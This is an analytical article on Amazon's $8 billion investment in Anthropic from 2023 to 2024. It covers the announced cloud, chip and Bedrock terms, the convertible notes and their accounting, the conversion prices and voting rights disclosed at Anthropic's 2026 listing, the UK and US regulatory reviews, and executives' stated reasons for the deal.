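# Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic, 2023–2024: terms and strategic rationale

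## The two companies and what they announced

Between September 2023 and November 2024, Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, in return for a minority stake. As part of the partnership, Anthropic chose Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as its main supplier of computing power and agreed to offer its models to AWS customers. The companies announced these terms in three stages, and the wording often sounds more binding than it is.

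| Date | Amazon's money | What Anthropic undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | Up to $4 billion, with $1.25 billion at first | AWS as primary cloud provider; use of Amazon's AI chips; long-term supply of models to AWS customers |
| 27 March 2024 | The remaining $2.75 billion | Nothing new |
| 22 November 2024 | A further $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion | AWS as primary training partner; a temporary fine-tuning privilege for AWS customers |

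### Anthropic and AWS in mid-2023

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in January 2021, and by early 2023 the company had begun to offer an assistant named Claude to outside partners, according to Google Cloud (2023). Claude is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that customers can adapt to many uses. Training one takes a lot of computing. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic estimated that its next leading model would need around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anthropic also implied that it relied on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs", the processors on which most developers train such models.

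Anthropic did not own computing on that scale. In *Amazon Anthropic*, an analysis published a week after the deal became public, Patel (2023) wrote that Anthropic's "biggest difficulty" was getting enough computing power to keep up with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Next Platform largely agreed, though it relied on rumours about Claude's size.

Google had already taken a stake of roughly 10% in Anthropic for $300 million, according to a Financial Times report cited by Mollman (2023). It also joined the $450 million funding round that Anthropic announced in May 2023. Anthropic in turn named Google Cloud its "preferred cloud provider", and Google said it would build large clusters of GPUs and of its own AI chips, called TPUs, for Anthropic to train and run its models on. Anthropic had also been an AWS customer since 2021, so it was buying from two rival clouds before Amazon invested.

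AWS rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. It was the largest business of its kind, with revenue of $80 billion in 2022 (Fortune, 2023) and nearly a third of the market (Meyer, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*, 2023). Its reputation in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was much worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023) attributed this to the lack of a hit product and a high-profile exclusive partner. Microsoft had both through its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which ran ChatGPT in Microsoft's data centres. Tarasov pointed out in *How Amazon Is Making Custom Chips To Catch Up* that AWS released its own language model, Titan, only months after Microsoft's investment. Patel was harsher, writing that Titan's development was going poorly and that Nvidia,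 the dominant maker of AI chips, was allotting AWS far fewer chips than its market share would suggest. Patel had been predicting AWS's decline since March, so this view was probably among the more pessimistic at the time.

In April 2023, AWS introduced Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers use foundation models from several developers without managing any hardware. It included Claude from the start, along with models from AI21 Labs, Stability AI and Amazon itself. Customers could also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Bedrock does this by training a separate copy of the base model that only that customer can access. The service was still in preview when the companies announced the Anthropic deal, and Amazon announced its general release afterwards.

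AWS also designed its own AI chips, Trainium mainly for training models and Inferentia for running trained models, which is called inference. In the April post, AWS advertised training costs up to 50% lower than on the other machines it rented out, and clusters of up to 30,000 Trainium chips. Patel judged both chips poorly suited to large language models. The Trainium users AWS named were Helixon, Money Forward and Amazon's own search team, none of which was a leading developer of foundation models.

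### September 2023: up to $4 billion

On 25 September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, said in a television interview reported by the Los Angeles Times that the initial investment was $1.25 billion. Amazon invested the money through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

Amazon said that, in exchange, Anthropic would use AWS as its "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models. Anthropic planned to run "the majority of its workloads on AWS". It would use Trainium and Inferentia to build, train and deploy its future models, and would work with AWS on later generations of the chips. It also made a "long-term commitment" to give AWS customers around the world access to future generations of its models through Bedrock,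 with early access to some features for customising them. Amazon's own engineers could also build on Claude through Bedrock.

AWS is Anthropic's "primary" provider, which puts it ahead of other suppliers without excluding them. Amazon applied the term to "mission critical" work, which neither company defined, and gave no share of spending or end date. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the partnership in 2024 and read the term narrowly. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, it described the supply of computing as "non-exclusive" and AWS as the primary provider "for certain workloads". That description carries more weight than either company's press release because neither company wrote it.

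Anthropic's own conduct supports the same conclusion. It had named Google Cloud its "preferred" provider less than eight months before it made AWS "primary", and Google had said in February that Anthropic's later systems, like Claude, would run on Google Cloud. Anthropic kept working with Google after the Amazon deal. Six weeks later, on 8 November 2023, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) said that Anthropic would also use Google's newest TPU chips for inference.

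According to the release, Anthropic "plans to" run the majority of its workloads on AWS, which is an intention rather than an obligation. Close to half could stay elsewhere, and Amazon did not say whether it was counting by money, chip hours or number of programs. The Los Angeles Times reported without qualification that Anthropic "will move most of its software" to AWS. A notice at the foot of the release lists "will" and "plan" among the words that mark forward-looking statements, and warns that actual results could differ materially.

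The Bedrock term comes closest to an obligation, because Amazon called it a commitment and tied it to future generations of models. On this wording, Anthropic could not offer Claude 2 to AWS customers and then withhold all later models. But the companies did not say how many years "long-term" covers, whether every model would reach Bedrock, or how soon after its release. Anthropic also did not promise to sell only through Bedrock. The Competition and Markets Authority called this commitment non-exclusive too, along with Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services.

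The contracts may have been stricter than the announcements suggest, since press releases leave things out. The US Federal Trade Commission, whose staff later had access to internal company documents, reported that partnerships of this kind gave cloud companies certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. A summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs adds that they required developers to spend large sums on their partner's cloud, though the September announcements mention no minimum spending.

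### Two accounts of the same chips

Anthropic published its own statement on the same day, and the two statements differ on chips. Amazon wrote that Anthropic "will train and deploy its future foundation models on AWS Trainium and Inferentia chips". Anthropic wrote in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that it would use the chips "in addition to existing solutions for model training and deployment".

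Both sentences can be true, since Amazon did not write "only" and a developer can train its models on Trainium and on other hardware too. But someone who read only Amazon's sentence would expect Anthropic to train all its future models on Amazon's chips, while Anthropic's describes adding a supplier and keeping the existing ones. Anthropic did not name the existing solutions, but Google's February announcement makes GPUs and TPUs the obvious candidates. The November expansion with Google also fits Anthropic's wording much better than it fits this broad reading of Amazon's. No announcement could establish how much work Anthropic actually moved to Trainium.

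### What Anthropic said would stay the same

Anthropic also said that Amazon would take a minority stake and that its own "corporate governance structure remains unchanged". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board, would continue to guide the company in line with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said that under this policy, its own rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, it would test new models before deploying them.

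Amazon confirmed the minority position in its release but mentioned neither the trust nor the policy. The assurances about them therefore come only from Anthropic, and Amazon did not publicly agree to respect them. The term "minority" rules out a majority holding but does not specify the size of the stake. An unchanged governance structure means that Amazon's investment did not change who elects the board, but it leaves open how much informal influence Amazon might have as a large investor and main supplier.

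Anthropic reported one safety commitment by Amazon. "As part of this agreement", it wrote, Amazon was committed to "promoting and implementing safety best practices on Amazon Bedrock". Neither company listed the practices or said who would check them. Amazon was more general in its own announcement. It cited the voluntary AI safety commitments that both companies had supported at the White House in July 2023, along with their work with standards bodies, and said this work would continue.

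### March 2024: the remaining $2.75 billion

Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion on 27 March 2024, bringing its total investment to $4 billion. Day and Metz (2024), in *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*, described the payment as completing the earlier deal. It came days before Amazon's agreement to make the second investment was due to lapse, according to CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024).

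Anthropic promised nothing further in return. Amazon repeated the September terms on cloud, chips and Bedrock with small changes of wording. It now said Anthropic "is using" AWS as its primary cloud provider, but still "will use" Trainium and Inferentia. The change of tense is consistent with a cloud arrangement that was under way and a chip arrangement that was still mostly ahead. Amazon did not repeat Anthropic's plan to run a majority of its workloads on AWS, though an omission from a blog post is weak evidence.

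Most of the post was about Bedrock, where the Claude 3 models had become available earlier that month. Amazon named around thirty organisations that were building on Claude there, including Pfizer, Delta Air Lines and Siemens.

### November 2024: a further $4 billion

The third announcement came on 22 November 2024 (PYMNTS, *Amazon Doubles Total Investment in Anthropic to $8 Billion*). Anthropic said Amazon was investing another $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion, and would remain a minority investor. This time Anthropic did not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Policy.

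The 2024 announcement added a new term, naming AWS Anthropic's "primary training partner" as well as its primary cloud provider. The cloud provider label, which dates from 2023, covered Anthropic's critical workloads as a whole, including the development of future models, whereas the new one makes AWS the main place for training specifically. Anthropic could still train models elsewhere, and the companies again did not publish what percentage of the work would go to AWS.

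The two announcements were more alike on chips than before, but they still differed. Amazon wrote that Anthropic "will use" Trainium and Inferentia to train and deploy its future foundation models. Anthropic wrote that it "plan[s] to leverage" the efficiency its engineers were getting from Trainium to train its most advanced models. It left out the phrase about existing solutions and did not mention Inferentia.

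Anthropic was more specific about the engineering, which it said was already under way. Its staff were working with Annapurna Labs, the AWS unit that designs the chips. They were writing kernels, the small low-level programs that control how a chip carries out each calculation, and contributing to Neuron, the software developers need to run models on Trainium. In September 2023 the companies had said only that they would collaborate on future chips. Anthropic's description of work in progress a year later is better evidence of commitment than another statement of intent would have been.

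### The fine-tuning privilege

The November announcement also contained the only openly exclusive term in the series. AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning new Claude models with their own data, a benefit they would "uniquely enjoy" for each model "for a period of time". Afterwards, Anthropic could offer fine-tuning of that model through other channels. Amazon did not say how long this period would last, and Anthropic did not promise that every new model could be fine-tuned.

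In September 2023, Amazon promised early access to customisation of Claude and a self-service tool for it in Bedrock. From the first quarter of 2024, AWS offered a guided version in which its specialists prepared a customer's data and worked with Anthropic's scientists on the tuned model. Self-service followed on 1 November 2024, three weeks before the new investment, but only for Claude 3 Haiku and only in one AWS region. Haiku was the smallest model in the Claude 3 family and was by then about eight months old. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service in which customers could fine-tune Claude.

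Claude 3 Haiku seems to have remained the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's documentation page *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists no other Claude model, though it covers much later Amazon models. AWS stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for Claude 3 Haiku in that region on 10 March 2026, when the model entered legacy status as defined in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and retired it there six months later. Private arrangements may have gone further, since the legal publisher LexisNexis already had a custom version of Claude 2 in 2023. The privilege covered "new Claude models", but AWS's public list includes no Claude model released after Amazon announced the privilege.

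## What securities filings and regulators reveal about the money and control

Amazon was a lender to Anthropic and owned none of its shares until early 2025, although it called its position a minority stake. As a listed company, Amazon has to report on its investments every quarter. Anthropic disclosed its side in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. The filings give payment dates and most of the terms that the announcements left out.

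### A stake that began as a loan

An investor in a convertible note lends the company a sum, called the principal, which the company must repay by a certain date unless the investor exchanges it for shares first. The number of shares is the principal divided by the conversion price. If the company becomes more valuable after the two sides fix that price, the investor still gets the same number of shares and keeps the whole increase in their value. If the company does badly, the investor can keep the note and ask for repayment, and a failed company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders.

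Amazon (2026) said in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that it had invested a total of $8.0 billion in these notes, in five instalments between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Amount | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | $1.25 billion | September 2023 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.75 billion | September 2023 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | About $1.3 billion | November 2024 |
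| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion | November 2024 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | November 2024 |

The late 2024 figure of $1.3 billion is the $5.3 billion Amazon had invested by the end of that year minus the $4 billion invested under the first agreement. The $2.75 billion was probably optional for Amazon, since CRN reported that the agreement would have lapsed within days. If so, Amazon had firmly committed less than a third of the "up to $4 billion" it announced in 2023. Amazon took about a year to pay the $4 billion it announced in November 2024.

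Amazon first converted some of its notes in the first quarter of 2025, about a year and a half after its first payment, and converted more in the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Each time it received non-voting preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares when a company pays out money.

### Where the gains appear in Amazon's accounts

Amazon reports the notes and the preferred stock differently, which makes its profits hard to interpret. It carries the notes at fair value, its estimate of what a buyer would pay for them. Increases go into "accumulated other comprehensive income", a part of shareholders' equity that bypasses net income. When Amazon converts a note into preferred stock, it moves the note's accumulated gain into net income. It then carries the stock at its value on conversion and adjusts that value, again through net income, when a transaction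 such as a new funding round sets a different price.

At the end of 2025, Amazon valued its remaining Anthropic notes at $45.8 billion, including a $39.5 billion gain that had never appeared in its net income. In the next quarter, it recorded a $4.5 billion gain on notes it converted and a $12.3 billion gain from the higher price of its Anthropic preferred stock. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) gives net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income that came mainly from Anthropic. Operating income, the profit from Amazon's own businesses, was $27.5 billion. The Anthropic gains brought in no cash.

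The valuations also involve considerable judgment. In *Adding it Up*, a newsletter analysis comparing Anthropic's filings with those of its partners, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September 2026. Anthropic, the borrower, valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day. Some gap is normal because a borrower takes its own credit risk into account, but neither company explained why the gap was $15.7 billion.

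Amazon's own figures were even further apart. It valued the notes at about $79 for each Anthropic share they could convert into, but carried its preferred stock at about $56 a share. Amazon still based the preferred stock's value on the last observable price, from a funding round in May and June, while its estimate for the notes accounted for the upcoming share offering.

Anthropic has to record a paper loss where Amazon records a gain, because the notes are a liability that grows as Anthropic's shares become more valuable. The resulting charge was $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it is a poor measure of how Anthropic's business was doing.

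### The conversion prices

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion in principal at that time. 董 (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, a Chinese-language report on the filing, that these notes were all of Anthropic's debt.

*Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, "depending on the year", without matching them to the two agreements. The higher price almost certainly belongs to the November 2024 agreement, and the lower one to what was left of the 2023 notes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the $6.2 billion converts into 1.84 billion shares, an average of $3.37 each. Converting about $2.2 billion at $2.09 and $4.0 billion at $5.05 would give that average, and $4.0 billion is the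 full size of the November 2024 agreement.

The difference between the two prices is large:

- At $2.09, $1 billion of notes becomes about 478 million shares, worth about $39.7 billion at the offering price.
- At $5.05, $1 billion of notes becomes about 198 million shares, worth about $16.4 billion.

A dollar invested under the second agreement, signed fourteen months after the first, bought about 41% as many shares as one invested under the first, but its value still grew more than sixteenfold.

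Amazon also has some protection if Anthropic's shares collapse. Any notes remaining after the listing convert at the lowest of the agreed price ($2.09 or $5.05), the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. Amazon would get more shares for its money if either of the last two were below the agreed price. With the shares at $83, this protection is worth very little.

### How a 12% cap allows a 14.6% holding

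Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived this cap for the listing but chose not to. Yet it held 14.6% of the company after the listing, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The two percentages use different totals. The 14.6% is Amazon's share of the 13.22 billion shares that existed after the offering. The 12% cap, as 董 explains, applies to Anthropic's "partially diluted" capital. A diluted count also includes unissued shares that someone has a right to receive, such as those promised to employees. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that including all of these would bring Anthropic's total to about 18.1 billion. If Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, which is likely but not certain, its 1.94 billion shares would be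 12% of a partially diluted total of about 16.1 billion. That falls between the other two counts, as a partially diluted total should.

| | Class N shares | Share of company | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held after the listing | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Still in notes | 1.55 billion | None until converted | $128 billion |
| Total if all notes converted | 3.48 billion | 23.6% | $289 billion |

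These percentages fell slightly the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the offering had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which reduced Amazon's holding to about 14.5%.

The cap affects when Amazon can convert its notes into shares much more than how much it stands to gain. At the listing, the notes converted into only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares. The rest can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, for example after Anthropic issues more shares. If some notes never convert, Anthropic must repay their principal in cash at maturity, which would be worth far less to Amazon than the shares at anywhere near their current price. In the meantime, the notes gain and lose value with the shares.

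### Returns on the first $8 billion and the later $10 billion

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, of which $8 billion came from the 2023 and 2024 deals, so crediting the whole gain to those deals would be misleading. The other $10 billion went into non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). Amazon bought the stock in two $5 billion purchases, at prices far above those of the earlier notes.

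The notes that remained just before the listing give the clearest measure of the return on the original investment. They had $6.2 billion of principal and carried a claim on shares worth $152.8 billion at the offering price, almost 25 times as much.

Amazon's other 1.64 billion shares are harder to divide, because they combine earlier conversions with the stock it bought in 2026. A rough split is possible:

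- **The later purchase.** Amazon seems to have made it in the May and June funding round, at $58.90 a share after adjusting for a later share split. That gives about 85 million shares.
- **The April purchase.** If Amazon paid what it was then carrying its existing preferred stock at, which works out at about $24 a share, it received some 210 million shares.

On these assumptions, the $10 billion was worth about $25 billion at the offering price, and the original $8 billion was worth about $265 billion, or 33 times the amount invested. The April price is a guess, but even if the true price was half or double that, the original notes would still account for more than 85% of the total value.

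The same arithmetic suggests that Amazon made its pre-listing conversions at well under $2.09 a share. Otherwise, it would have had to buy its 2026 stock at an average of less than $13 a share. Anthropic may have wanted to conceal such prices when it blacked out parts of the contracts it filed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists several conversion prices among the redactions.

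These are all paper values. Amazon could not sell hundreds of millions of shares without affecting the price, and it would owe tax on the gain.

### Votes and board seats

Amazon has a large economic interest in Anthropic but almost no formal power over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that Class N stock, held mainly by business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary Class A stock but no vote, "except as otherwise required by law". If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Amazon can't gain votes by converting more notes, and would have none in ordinary matters even if it held 23.6% of the company.

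Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so Amazon and all the public shareholders together could not outvote them. Amazon told reporters in 2024 that its investment did not give it a director or an observer on Anthropic's board.

Amazon's accounts are consistent with this. US accounting rules require a company to consolidate another business, meaning to include all its results in its own, if it can direct the activities that matter most to that business and has a large enough share of its gains or losses. Amazon does not consolidate Anthropic, and it does not classify Anthropic among the companies over which it has "significant influence" but not control. The second classification is weaker evidence because that category is mainly for common stock,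 and Amazon held notes and preferred stock. Amazon made both judgments itself, though its auditors had to accept them.

Amazon's lack of votes also reduces what investors learn. The prospectus sections on major holders and their dealings with the company cover only holders of voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that this leaves out Anthropic's largest business relationships, including Amazon's. Anthropic did describe Amazon's terms elsewhere in the prospectus.

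### What the UK and US authorities decided

In September 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under UK merger law. A deal qualifies only if the companies have "ceased to be distinct", which can happen when one gains "material influence" over the other's policy, a much lower standard than control. The deal must also be large enough. At the time, this meant either that the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased their share.

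The authority found that the partnership met neither test of size, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It neither cleared the partnership of competition concerns nor found that Amazon lacked influence. It also made its decision before Amazon committed its second $4 billion and before Amazon owned any shares.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. In their January 2025 report, FTC staff described the cloud companies' rights and raised concerns that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for an AI developer to change cloud supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and commercial information.

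To protect confidential information, the staff often described terms without saying which partnership contained them, so Amazon may not have held every right described in the report. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships had broken the law.

The form of the investment probably helped Amazon with regulators. Newsquawk commented that non-voting preferred stock has historically kept such deals outside formal merger review, though they have still drawn attention from competition authorities. This doesn't show that Amazon chose the structure for that reason.

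### Influence without votes

Lina Khan opened the US inquiry as chair of the FTC. When Anthropic listed, she told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported. Her concern does not depend on votes, because a company that supplies most of a developer's computing, sells its products and owns a large part of it may be able to pressure it without a board seat.

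Anthropic makes much of the same case in its own prospectus, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The cloud companies might put their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's rivals, ahead of Anthropic's, or use what they learn about Anthropic to improve competing products, such as Amazon's Nova models. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is not evidence that Amazon has done any of these things.

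Both companies denied any hidden control when the UK authority looked into the deal in 2024. Amazon called its investment limited and stressed that Anthropic ran its models on several clouds. Anthropic said it was an independent company whose partnerships did not reduce the independence of its governance or its freedom to work with others.

The companies are right about formal control, and Anthropic's later filings support them, but their reply is less convincing on influence. By 2026, Amazon's investment was no longer "limited", and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over about ten years, regardless of how much it actually used. A serious dispute with Amazon would therefore be expensive for Anthropic. Its best protection is probably its other large supplier, Google, which it could turn to if Amazon treated it badly. But Google is also a competitor and a non-voting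 investor, so relying on it would create the same kind of conflict.

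## How executives justified the investment

Executives at the two companies gave four reasons for the investment. Amazon Bedrock customers wanted a choice of leading models. Anthropic, as a demanding customer, would help Amazon improve its Trainium chips and sell them to others. Amazon could use Claude in its own products. Anthropic needed large amounts of money and computing power to keep up with its rivals. Journalists and analysts mostly said instead that Amazon was trying to catch up with Microsoft and OpenAI.

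| Date | Speaker | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2023 | Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon | Claude makes Bedrock more useful; Anthropic helps improve Trainium; Amazon's businesses can build on Claude |
| September–December 2023 | Adam Selipsky, chief executive of AWS | Customers want several models, close to their data; Anthropic needs computing and can help improve the chips |
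| September 2023 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Trainium for future models; more organisations can use Claude |
| March 2024 | Swami Sivasubramanian, head of AI at AWS | Claude, Trainium and Bedrock together help customers |
| May 2024 | Amodei | Two cloud partners keep Anthropic more independent; training costs will rise steeply |
| November 2024 | Jassy | Trainium's price and performance; AWS's new role in training |
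| November 2024 | Matt Garman, Selipsky's successor at AWS | Demand for Claude on Bedrock; joint work on Trainium |
| November 2024 | Amodei | Bedrock's many customers; Trainium for the most advanced models |

### Jassy's three layers

Jassy divides generative AI into three layers. The bottom layer is computing, especially chips. The middle layer is models, which AWS sells as a service through Bedrock, and the top layer is applications such as ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported this description in July 2023, more than two months before the deal, so Jassy did not invent it to justify investing in Anthropic.

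In Amazon's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Jassy placed Anthropic in the bottom two of the three layers, as a user of Trainium and a supplier of models to Bedrock. Each layer helps the other commercially, since AWS earns money when a company uses Claude through Bedrock and can buy fewer Nvidia chips if Claude runs on Amazon's. Still, the three layers cover nearly everything in generative AI, so almost any large AI investment would have fitted at least one.

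### A choice of models for Bedrock customers

On the day of the first announcement, Selipsky argued for offering customers a choice, because no single solution would suit them all (Confino, *What is Anthropic?*, 2023). In December, he told Hadero that the idea of one company supplying all the world's models was "just not realistic" (*AWS Chief Talks AI, Amazon's Investment In Anthropic And Cloud Cost Cutting*, 2023).

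Jassy's practical reason on the October call was that companies often tested a very large model, liked the results, and then found it too expensive or too slow for their application. He said they were therefore trying models of many types and sizes, and that Bedrock made it easy to move between them.

Selipsky pointed out that many companies already had "their data platforms on AWS" and would want their AI in the same place. Without a leading model, AWS risked losing their AI work to Microsoft or Google, and perhaps other work with it. Offering many weaker models would not have removed that risk. Colvin and Robison (2023), in *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important*, judged that none of AWS's models had matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, so AWS needed a supplier that might build one that did.

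This explains why Amazon wanted Claude better than why it wanted a stake in Anthropic. Bedrock had offered Claude since April 2023, and AWS sold other developers' models without announcing investments of anything like $4 billion in those developers. The deal added Anthropic's commitment to supply future models and early access to customisation features, both of which an ordinary supplier could have refused.

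### A demanding customer for Trainium

Selipsky expected Anthropic's staff, "world experts" in their field, to help AWS improve its chips by training and running models on them. Training very large models can expose faults and bottlenecks that smaller users may never encounter, and AWS can fix these in the next version of the chip. Designing a chip also costs about the same whether AWS installs a thousand or a million, so a very large customer lowers the average cost per chip.

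Jassy also saw Anthropic as an advertisement. On the October call, he said GPUs were hard to get and called Anthropic's decision to train on Trainium "really a statement". Brad Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Colvin and Robison how AWS might sell Claude to customers. He said AWS would win if it could offer Claude at, hypothetically, a third of the cost of hosting OpenAI's GPT.

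Anthropic's choice of Amazon's AI chips in 2023 was weak evidence of their quality, since Amazon was investing up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In Amazon's April 2024 shareholder letter, Jassy named six users of the chips, including Airbnb and Snap, but called only Anthropic a leading maker of foundation models. He also acknowledged that developers had trained nearly all the leading models on Nvidia chips. Amazon therefore had a lot to gain from Anthropic's work with its chips.

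### Claude in Amazon's own products

The 2023 deal let Amazon's engineers build on Claude, and Jassy expected the collaboration to improve "many customer experiences, short and long-term", according to Amazon. Access to Claude would also give Amazon's product teams an alternative if the company's own models were late or weak.

Executives made little of the argument that Amazon could use Claude in its own products. Jassy's prepared remarks on the October call covered generative AI in Amazon's shops, advertising and Alexa, and credited the new Alexa to a model Amazon had built. The April 2024 letter described Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and a more capable Alexa. Neither mentioned Claude in these passages. Internal use was probably a side benefit rather than a reason to invest billions, especially since Amazon could have paid for access like any other customer.

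### Anthropic's need for money and computing

Selipsky told Hadero that Anthropic was training larger models and had seen a chance to get "a very large amount of compute capacity" from AWS. In May 2024, Amodei estimated that training a model cost about $100 million and said he expected the figure to reach $100 billion eventually, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Defends Partnerships With Amazon, Google* (2024). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, expected more deals with a similar structure.

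A cloud company can supply an AI developer with both money and computing power. The arrangement also benefits the cloud company, because AI developers spend much of what they raise on computing, so some of Amazon's investment would return to AWS as revenue. Amazon's executives did not give this reason in the announcements.

Amodei's statements in the announcements were more about customers than money. In September 2023, he said Claude had seen "significant organic adoption from AWS customers". In November 2024, he called the collaboration "instrumental" in bringing Claude to tens of thousands of customers on Bedrock, according to Amazon. Anthropic was less than three years old when it made the deal, and AWS gave it a quick way to reach large organisations that were already AWS customers.

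### Catching up with Microsoft

Most press coverage gave a simpler explanation, that Amazon was trying to catch up in AI. *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (Ludlow, Day and Bass, 2023) ran under a headline that described Amazon as playing "catch-up". The Los Angeles Times quoted Poonam Goyal of Bloomberg Intelligence, who wrote that Amazon was "taking Microsoft's perceived AI leadership seriously". Six months later, Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester was harsher, calling the investment "a little bit of a desperation call" by Jassy in response to shareholders in *Why Amazon's multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn't the game-changer* (Goldman, 2024).

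None of the executives publicly accepted this interpretation, but Selipsky did not flatly deny it. When Colvin and Robison asked whether AWS was catching up, Selipsky replied, "We're about three steps into a 10K race", and said it didn't really matter who was half a step ahead. In July, before the deal, Jassy had dismissed the excitement over Microsoft and Google as a "hype cycle".

Selipsky came closer to acknowledging competitive pressure in a remark that Amazon republished: "Our customers need us to have great generative AI capabilities." A cloud company with its own leading model would have had less reason to invest in another developer. The size of the deal is also a sign of competitive pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times, an investment near $4 billion would be the largest known deal directly related to AWS, which usually built its own products.

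Amazon therefore very likely invested partly to catch up. This motive is compatible with the argument about customer choice, since the customers who wanted a leading model were the ones AWS risked losing to Microsoft.

### Objections in 2023 and 2024

Google complicated the case for the investment because it had also invested in Anthropic and sold Claude through its cloud. Goldman argued that the alliance would not "instantly distinguish or differentiate Amazon from the competition". Selipsky had already rejected the idea of a "proxy war" with Google in answer to a similar question from Hadero. He said the relationships were not exclusive but that most of Anthropic's work would run on AWS.

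That reply is convincing for companies that already had their data on AWS, since they could use Claude without moving it. It is less convincing as a reason for Google's customers to switch to AWS, since Google could offer them the same model.

Amodei told Bloomberg that having both Amazon and Google as partners gave Anthropic more "independence" than OpenAI had with Microsoft. This is a good reason for Anthropic to want both investors, but not for Amazon to welcome Google, since some of Amazon's money would help develop a product that its competitor also sold.

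Amazon was also developing models that would compete with Claude. It already sold Titan, and there were reports of a larger model, Olympus. When Hadero asked about Olympus, Selipsky said to expect several more versions of Amazon's own models because there was "no one model to rule them all". This fits with offering customers a choice, though Anthropic could reasonably worry that AWS would favour its own products. In the shareholder letter attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025), Jassy promoted Amazon's newer Nova models for their lower cost and faster responses, which left room for Claude at the expensive end of the range.

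Woo's more serious objection to the chip argument was that asking developers to rework their software for Amazon's chips was "a huge ask". "Everyone builds on CUDA", she told Goldman, referring to Nvidia's programming platform. Jassy's general answer was that Amazon's chips offered better performance for the price and were easier to get.

Bedrock is a stronger answer to Woo's objection because its customers do not program the chips themselves. Once Anthropic has adapted Claude to Trainium, every company that uses Claude through Bedrock can benefit without changing its software. The objection still applied to Anthropic, which had to adapt Claude, and to any other developer training its own models.

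### From customer choice towards chips

In 2023, Selipsky cited customer choice first, although Amazon was already describing its chips as "at the center of our work with Anthropic". Rama reported in *AWS Completes Investment in Claude AI Maker Anthropic* that Sivasubramanian mentioned Trainium and Bedrock together in March 2024.

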